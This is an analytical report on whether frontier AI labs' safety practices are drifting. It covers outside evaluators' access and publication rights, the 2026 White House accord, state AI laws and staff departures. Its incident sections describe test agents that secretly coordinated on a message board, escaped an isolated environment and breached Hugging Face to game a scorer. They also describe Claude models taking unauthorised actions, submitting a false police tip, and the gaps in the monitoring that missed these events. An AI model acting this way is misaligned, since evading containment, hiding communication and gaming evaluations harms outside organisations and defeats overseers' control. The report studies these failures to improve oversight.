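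### What gives outside scrutiny its force

Outside scrutiny can slow drift because outsiders don't have to meet the company's release date and haven't grown used to its earlier results. It may help even when the outsiders find nothing, since staff who expect a stranger to check their reasoning have a motive to be careful. How much pressure outsiders exert depends on

- their access to internal models, records and staff
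- how much time and how many people they have
- whether their income depends on the company
- whether they can publish findings the company dislikes
- whether they can delay or stop a release.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that findings need to influence the company's decisions. A company could give testers excellent access, then ignore their report and release the model on schedule. Testers' access and publication rights have improved a good deal since 2024, but no tester can block a release.

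### Government institutes and the o1 tests

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the US institute and its British counterpart, AISI, jointly tested OpenAI's o1.

NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, reported mixed results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The model solved 45 percent of the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, against 35 percent for the best comparison model, but 36 percent of the British institute's "apprentice" hacking challenges, against 46 percent for the best comparison model. The version the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so they had to build workarounds, and they warned that a better-optimised version might score higher. They called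 their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

OpenAI saw the findings before it released o1 on 5 December 2024. The public summary appeared on 18 December, too late for anyone else to object before the launch. AISI did not publish its biology findings.

Government testers can draw on expertise that private groups lack. Specialists from the National Security Agency, for example, helped with the American hacking tests. But testers who are independent of companies may still be influenced by politicians. Although the American centre, now called CAISSI, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This may make it harder for them to publish a result that embarrasses the administration or a company it favours.

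### What private testers could publish

Private groups did much of the other testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, as well as the two government institutes. It also said that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 and the final release candidates.

OpenAI's contracts with external testers gave it a lot of control over what they could say. The company published excerpts from some of these contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers had to get written approval before publishing anything. One excerpt defined confidential information to include the testers' own work and the terms of the agreement, so a tester might not have been free to explain what it had left out. OpenAI said it checked drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and several groups did publish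 reports on its models. It offered to pay every tester regardless of the results. Some declined, but they still depended on OpenAI for access to its next model.

External testers got better terms in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies controlled which non-public information was released, but METR could tell readers whether redactions had affected its conclusions. It said the companies had not removed anything important, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

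METR began to examine companies' arguments and defences as well as their models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research, then updated the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the published case. Separately, METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Testing a finished model would probably not have revealed them.

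### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and called on other developers to do the same. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work on these terms. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

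Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their inner workings.

| Arrangement | Access | Redaction | Publication | Company veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes, o1, 2024 | Pre-release model for a limited time | Terms not stated | Summary after release | Terms not stated |
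| OpenAI's outside testers, 2025 | Early versions, some without safeguards | OpenAI reviews drafts | Needs written approval | Yes |
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | Best internal models and their raw reasoning | Companies control non-public information | METR says whether redactions matter | Only over non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Employee-like | Anthropic can remove non-public information | METR says whether redactions matter | None over conclusions |
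| Apollo at OpenAI, 2026 | Selected models, training records and staff | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports | None over unfavourable findings |
| METR at OpenAI, 2026 | Records and versions from one large training run | Confidential information | Independent, with possible delays | None over conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | A few models and selected alignment tests | Non-public information | Nothing on internal-only models | Only over internal-only models |
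| Goodfire at OpenAI, 2026 | Models' internal workings | Confidential information | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers | None over conclusions |

The OpenAI arrangements are much narrower than the one at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control of them.

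Assessors have particular difficulty talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell the company before any substantive conversation, which might deter an employee with a complaint about a manager. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

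*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation of a further restriction: it can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer said that a monitor was often switched off. Apollo could look for logs to prove it, or ask OpenAI to confirm it and tell readers if the company refused. The restriction protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also makes warnings harder to pass on when the only evidence is someone's experience.

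Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but he argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. He also notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a White House pledge without mentioning the earlier, stronger one. Both his praise and his criticism seem right, because OpenAI had weakened a promise within about two months but gave its assessors better rights than the testers it worked with in 2025. Whether this looks like a retreat or progress depends on whether one measures from September or from 2025.

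OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers routinely allow this time for software flaws, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But the delay would weaken scrutiny if a company could use it to release a model before the problems were published.

### More access, more secrets

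METR published the first major result of the new access on 5 November, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had started work in August, before Anthropic announced the arrangement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

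METR could share its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information. In its pilot earlier in the year, METR had seen far less and reported few important redactions. Deeper access may therefore give the public better-informed conclusions that are harder to check.

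Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with established standards, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks relying on private judgement will make such standards harder to develop. This is a strong argument for publishing more, but outsiders don't need a complete science of AI risk to check whether a company really runs its monitors.

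METR's independence is also in dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

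METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, though it did receive free use of the company's models. Its criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that friendship hasn't silenced it. The objection about size is harder to answer. Bot Mutiny reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, and included about fifteen interviews:

2.5 × 11 = 27.5 person-weeks.

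That is roughly half a year of one person's work to assess how fast a leading AI company is progressing. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is also weakest where Gyges attacks it, because Anthropic could end METR's access, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

Five days after METR published its work, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold. The scrutiny may have prompted the announcement, though Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

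Transluce probably comes closer than any other assessor to being able to hold back a model. It will send an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can delay a release. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking, bring in independent evaluators, and have a board-level committee review progress. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

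The accord is entirely voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the administration presented the accord alongside an executive order, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

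The original accord had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

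These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word. But the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the company's own standards, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The auditor's contract therefore matters more than the pledge to hire one, because a company could hire a respected firm on time, give it a narrow assignment and receive its report long after releasing the next model.

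### What the law requires

The legal requirements are still modest, and several had not taken effect by early December 2026. The dates and duties for the American states come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rule | When it applies | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
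| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce severe risks; the code offers one way to comply |

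Signing the EU code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they search for evaluators and can't find any. The second exception could matter because few organisations can do this work.

The federal government has no general law of this kind, but it can act against a particular model. In June 2026, a US order suspended Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that same month. This power is far stronger than any tester's. But a company can't plan its safeguards around a government order as it can around a published standard, and Congress has not set a test that models must pass before release.

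### How a legal duty changes the question of drift

A company that tests or reports voluntarily can stop by changing its own policy. Anthropic ended its pause commitment this way in February 2026. But California law requires Anthropic to report incidents, and it could stop only by breaking the law or persuading the state to change it. Its rivals have the same duty, so it also can't argue that reporting puts it at a disadvantage.

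But this protects only what the law specifies. SB 53 doesn't set a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model. If a developer materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026, while SB 53 was in force. A developer could lengthen its testing intervals step by step, as Alaska Airlines did with its maintenance intervals, without breaking this law.

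SB 53 does make it riskier for a company to fall short of its framework unnoticed. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex, where earlier critics could only accuse companies of breaking a promise. Someone still has to enforce the law, though, and the penalties are small. The maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, that would be

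$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

For the largest developers it would be far less. Bad publicity, lawsuits and the attention of regulators may worry them more than the fine.

### Lobbying against stricter rules

Developers can't relax a legal duty on their own, but they can try to block or weaken a bill before it passes. California's SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits from 2026 and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, then said the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Illinois has since passed a law requiring annual audits, but these start two years later than California's would have.

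New York's law also became weaker after legislators passed it in 2025. The original version would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without that prohibition and with a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, one of the law's sponsors.

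This resembles the influence that the shipowners Rasmussen described gained over the bodies checking their ships. This kind of drift is harder to see in a company's record, because the company breaks no promise when a proposed rule fails to pass.

Companies sometimes support regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and in August 2026 OpenAI proposed that California expand its requirements. But Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and Duball reports that Congress is deadlocked after earlier attempts to override the states' AI laws. If Congress overrode those laws without setting equivalent rules, several of these duties would become voluntary again for every developer.

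## Warnings missed before the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Frameworks, system cards and laws mostly show what companies promise and report. There is much less evidence of what their staff do when something looks wrong in their daily work. The Hugging Face incident is the main exception, because OpenAI afterwards published an account of the warnings its staff had received, with dates.

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it never meant to release. The test ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Copies of the models, working as agents, found a way to leave each other messages and got onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face and took passwords, private code and some private data. METR's *Brief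 independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | None described |
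| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning OpenAI's internal network | On-call staff trace this to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashes an internal software service, and staff find that someone has taken administrator control of it | Staff take the service offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild it |
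| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI doesn't know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a breach | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flags odd activity inside OpenAI | Staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
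| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | – |

The first sighting came 46 days before the breach began, and the June alert came 14 days before.

OpenAI discovered its own role partly by luck. The alert of 19 July was about what agents were doing to OpenAI's systems, and staff at first saw no link to Hugging Face. They made the connection a day later, when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate because it never alerted the researchers running the test.

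OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have", which admits a mistake rather than only the possibility of an earlier response.

### Evidence that anomalies had become normal

Drift at OpenAI would mean that staff had grown used to agents misbehaving and no longer treated it as a reason to act. The best evidence for this is the decision of 27 June. The alarm worked, and responders correctly established that agents were using a message board nobody had given them and moving through the network. They still advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as the on-call staff's determination, but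 OpenAI says only that they "advised" it, which leaves open whether anyone more senior made the decision.

The restart on 7 July also fits this pattern. Staff had found that their own test had led to an administrator-level break-in. They closed the route, reported the flaw to the software's maker and resumed testing within two days. They handled the flaw competently, but the larger question was why agents kept looking for flaws.

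OpenAI says the leaders handling the July break-in didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. But one team had seen it in May, and the on-call responders had identified it in June. This resembles the structural secrecy that Barkett and colleagues describe. It also matches two of the five signs of drift, which are that people reinterpret warnings as normal and that nobody keeps track of the total.

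Staff had reasons to find the behaviour unremarkable. OpenAI describes cheating on tasks as a long-standing problem in all current frontier models, and most cases are minor, such as looking up an answer on a public website. ExploitGym is also a hacking test, so an agent that scans a network during it may look like it is doing what its testers asked.

But the published sequence of events is short for a case of normalization. NASA's waivers built up over many shuttle missions, whereas OpenAI's account includes one clear decision to carry on despite a warning and one restart after repairs, all within about six weeks of the first sighting. If the on-call staff would have given the same advice in January, their judgement hadn't drifted, though it may have been poor.

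It is also unclear whether OpenAI's staff had a rule to depart from. The company had a response plan for AI safety incidents, but it started adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour only after the breach, including which behaviours staff must escalate and who can stop a run.

### Evidence that OpenAI had never built the control

The other reading is that OpenAI's practice stayed roughly the same while its models became too capable for it. OpenAI ran monitors on most of its internal coding agents and many of its frontier training runs to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. These monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", but nobody had switched them off or learned to ignore them.

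OpenAI had also designed the test environment around its understanding of the threat at the time, balancing security against the need for some work to access software packages or web pages. It had trained the internal model to be unusually persistent, and the model had learned to work with other agents. When OpenAI later examined one of the training runs behind the model, it found that agents had probed systems they had no reason to access more often as training progressed. The safety margin had therefore shrunk, even if OpenAI's practice had not changed.

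OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system, as it stood in late August, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. By then the company had expanded the system and studied the incident closely, so the estimate is weaker evidence that the monitors used in early July would have caught the agents if those monitors had covered ExploitGym.

The lack of monitoring, which is well documented, explains why nobody intervened between 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet, and 13 July. It doesn't explain the decision on 27 June, when OpenAI had a warning and people looking at it. The normalization of warnings is a plausible explanation for that decision, but the public evidence can't confirm it.

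The gap in monitoring may also have resulted from the pressure Rasmussen described. That would be the case if someone had proposed monitoring evaluations and a manager had refused because of the cost.

### Internal records that would decide between them

OpenAI's published account has the times of events almost to the minute but very little about what its employees were thinking. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, makes this complaint: *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* notes that the report quotes essentially no reasoning from the models "nor any OpenAI employee reasoning either". Several kinds of record would help:

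- The on-call log for 27 June. Staff who wrote that agents "always do this" would support normalization. Staff who had no guidance on agents that communicate without permission would support the other reading.
- Earlier alerts from tests and training runs, with the action taken each time. A falling share of stopped runs would be good evidence of drift, and a steady share would count against it.
- The May team's messages. They may have reported what they saw and received no answer, or never thought it worth reporting.
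- Discussions about which runs to monitor, which would show whether anyone had considered evaluations and what they decided.
- The approval for the restart on 7 July. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that month, and the approval might show whether the schedule mattered. There is no public evidence that it did.

OpenAI says it is still reviewing the processes and working practices that shaped its response, so it may eventually answer some of these questions.

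### The limits of the outside inquiry

The independent investigation studied the agents and not the company, so it can't answer these questions. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. With so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

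OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sighting in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary with the same title as the full report, lists other exclusions: how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

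OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the scope and terms of the work. METR said the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also disclosed that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said this concern had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

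OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out, and for giving them the models' raw reasoning. But the investigation studied the models in great detail without asking who had approved the safety checks before the incident, so it revealed more about the models than about OpenAI's safety practices.

### OpenAI's changes to monitoring and escalation

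OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the internal model five days later. It also paused work on other models, including some of Astra's training, while it secured its research systems.

The longer-lasting change is that OpenAI now requires wider monitoring for models at least as capable as Sol. This monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers, so a test on 1,000 chips would need about 200 more. With Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to customers' use of the model with tools.

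OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the alert is severe, staff then have the 30 minutes already described to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. On 19 July, the security alert came at 12:03 and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37:

17:37 − 12:03 = 5 hours 34 minutes.

During those hours the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

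The rule on pausing also reverses the burden of proof. In June the test continued because nobody thought it needed to stop, but under the new rule a severe alert stops the activity unless someone can show it is safe to continue. This directly addresses the kind of normalization that Barkett and colleagues describe. However, the rule applies only if the system rates an alert as severe, and OpenAI was still defining its severity levels in August. An alert about agents scanning an internal network during a hacking test might not be rated severe.

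False alarms could also weaken the rule. If nearly all pages turn out to be harmless, staff will learn to clear them quickly, and the 30-minute check could become a formality. OpenAI is working on tools to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

Doing less to save computing power is a constant temptation because the savings are much easier to measure than the lost safety, as they were with Alaska Airlines' maintenance.

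### Anthropic's incidents and the false police tip

Anthropic had also missed incidents. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts overlooked some test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth case, undetected since January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

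Anthropic responded much as OpenAI had. It paused some training and moved teams to security work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a human, so blocking the action doesn't depend on how quickly someone responds to the alert.

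The British government's testers at AISI had a similar gap. In 9 of AISI's 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was standard in its hacking tests at the time. AISI doesn't sell models or compete with companies that do, so commercial pressure is a poor explanation for its practice. This favours the view that testers everywhere were using arrangements designed for weaker models.

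On 9 October Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on less serious behaviour. It describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data or used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

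In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Both Fortune and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) say that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports the police's complaint that the company hadn't informed them for months. The public dates don't show how much of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip.

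The false tip did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but it exposes a weakness in rules based on capability. A model can waste police time with a false tip even if it is poor at hacking. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, is well below the level at which OpenAI's new monitoring becomes compulsory. OpenAI says it eventually aims to monitor all work in which a model has tools.

Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This step is stricter than monitoring the agents more closely, and the company took it after incidents it considered minor, so it was not growing used to them. But the tests are now less realistic, since customers use Claude on the live web. Anthropic will therefore have a good technical reason to restore access, and the conditions it sets when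 it does will be better evidence about drift than the suspension.

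## Departures of safety staff and closures of safety teams

OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their incidents contain little about what their employees were thinking, so former employees are an important source. Safety staff who leave can tell outsiders what they saw. They also stop objecting from inside, which leaves the company with less internal opposition unless someone else takes over that role. A departure may have only one of these effects, since a researcher who resigns quietly tells outsiders nothing, and one who complains loudly may have had little influence inside the company.

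### Three closed teams at OpenAI

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other groups, ending the team after ten months. Sutskever had taken part in the board's brief removal of Altman six months before he resigned.

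Leike wrote that in recent years safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Goldman and Kahn's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). His team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled to get computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never come close to receiving its 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

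The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of what OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the whole amount would equal

20 percent ÷ 10 = 2 percent

of the new total. OpenAI could therefore have kept its word while safety research got a shrinking share. If Fortune's sources were right, it didn't do even that, which makes this a fairly pure case of Snook's practical drift.

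Altman conceded that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Greg Brockman, the company's president, then wrote that delaying releases for safety work would be acceptable.

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The team advised on how OpenAI and the rest of society should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do any mental task at least as well as a person. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that the team's leader, Miles Brundage, had resigned and had said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI. OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and the other members to various teams.

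OpenAI had created a third team, Mission Alignment, the month before. The blog post *Sidebar* (2026) says that the company had dissolved it by February 2026, and counts it with Superalignment as a safety oversight structure. That overstates its role, since its main job was to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI described the closure as routine reorganisation. It gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist and reassigned the other six or seven members.

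The closure of the Superalignment team is by far the strongest evidence that OpenAI lost internal pressure against drift, because that team did technical research and had a measurable claim on resources. None of the three teams was responsible for the dangerous-capability evaluations that OpenAI runs before a release.

Johannes Heidecke took over safety systems at OpenAI when Lilian Weng left in 2024, and he defended the company's shorter testing times in 2025. Mia Glaese has since replaced him, and she leads research as well as safety. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told WIRED that safety work should be integrated with model development and have an earlier, more direct role in launch decisions.

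Barkett and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They want safety staff to report outside the chain of managers who are under pressure to ship, and to have authority to delay a release without those managers overriding them. Integration might have helped before the Hugging Face breach, when different teams each had part of the warning. It would do less to address Leike's complaint, because a leader responsible for both research and safety still has to divide the chips between them.

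### What they saw and what they predicted

Former employees' statements often mix observations with forecasts, and the forecasts usually get the headlines. The table separates them for the best-known cases.

| Former employee | Left | Reported seeing | Predicted or concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | OpenAI, Feb 2024 | Long periods when hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | AGI might be only a few years away |
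| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, Apr 2024 | Lobbying and communications staff gaining influence over what researchers published | OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Shortages of computing power for safety research | OpenAI was not on course to solve the problems of its next models |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, Oct 2024 | Tight limits on what he could publish | Neither the companies nor the world were ready for AGI |
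| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, Sep 2026 | Senior people expressing fear in private | Companies in a race will cut corners |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, by early Oct 2026 | Too little care as one launch followed another | Failures will grow as models become more capable |

Coxon's resignation attracted the most attention, but it is weak evidence of drift. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. Rasmussen's theory makes the same prediction, so Coxon's warning applies the theory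 more than it tests it. Coxon had also been at Anthropic for only four months, too short a time to see its practice change much.

He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss him as self-interested, though he still has equity in OpenAI. Two senior researchers who remained at Anthropic supported part of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (The Next Web, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. They confirmed what people at the company believe about AI, but neither described a safety procedure that Anthropic had relaxed.

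Robinson was in a better position to see how releases worked. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he said the company's "culture is broken". He thought its method of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards was bound to cause occasional failures, and that these were getting bigger (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

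Most of this evidence describes a shrinking safety margin, not drift. Robinson said that OpenAI has long worked by trial and error, and that its errors have become more dangerous because its models are more capable. Leike, by contrast, said that practice had changed and that safety had become a lower priority relative to products over several years.

Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The same week, it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its own safety tests, which is evidence that the company doesn't always put the launch first. As Rasmussen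 pointed out, backup layers can hide the erosion of any one of them, so Robinson's remedy would also require someone to keep checking each layer separately.

### Where the accounts agree

Agreement about a particular practice is more useful evidence than several people complaining about "culture", since they may only be repeating one another. There are four main examples of such agreement.

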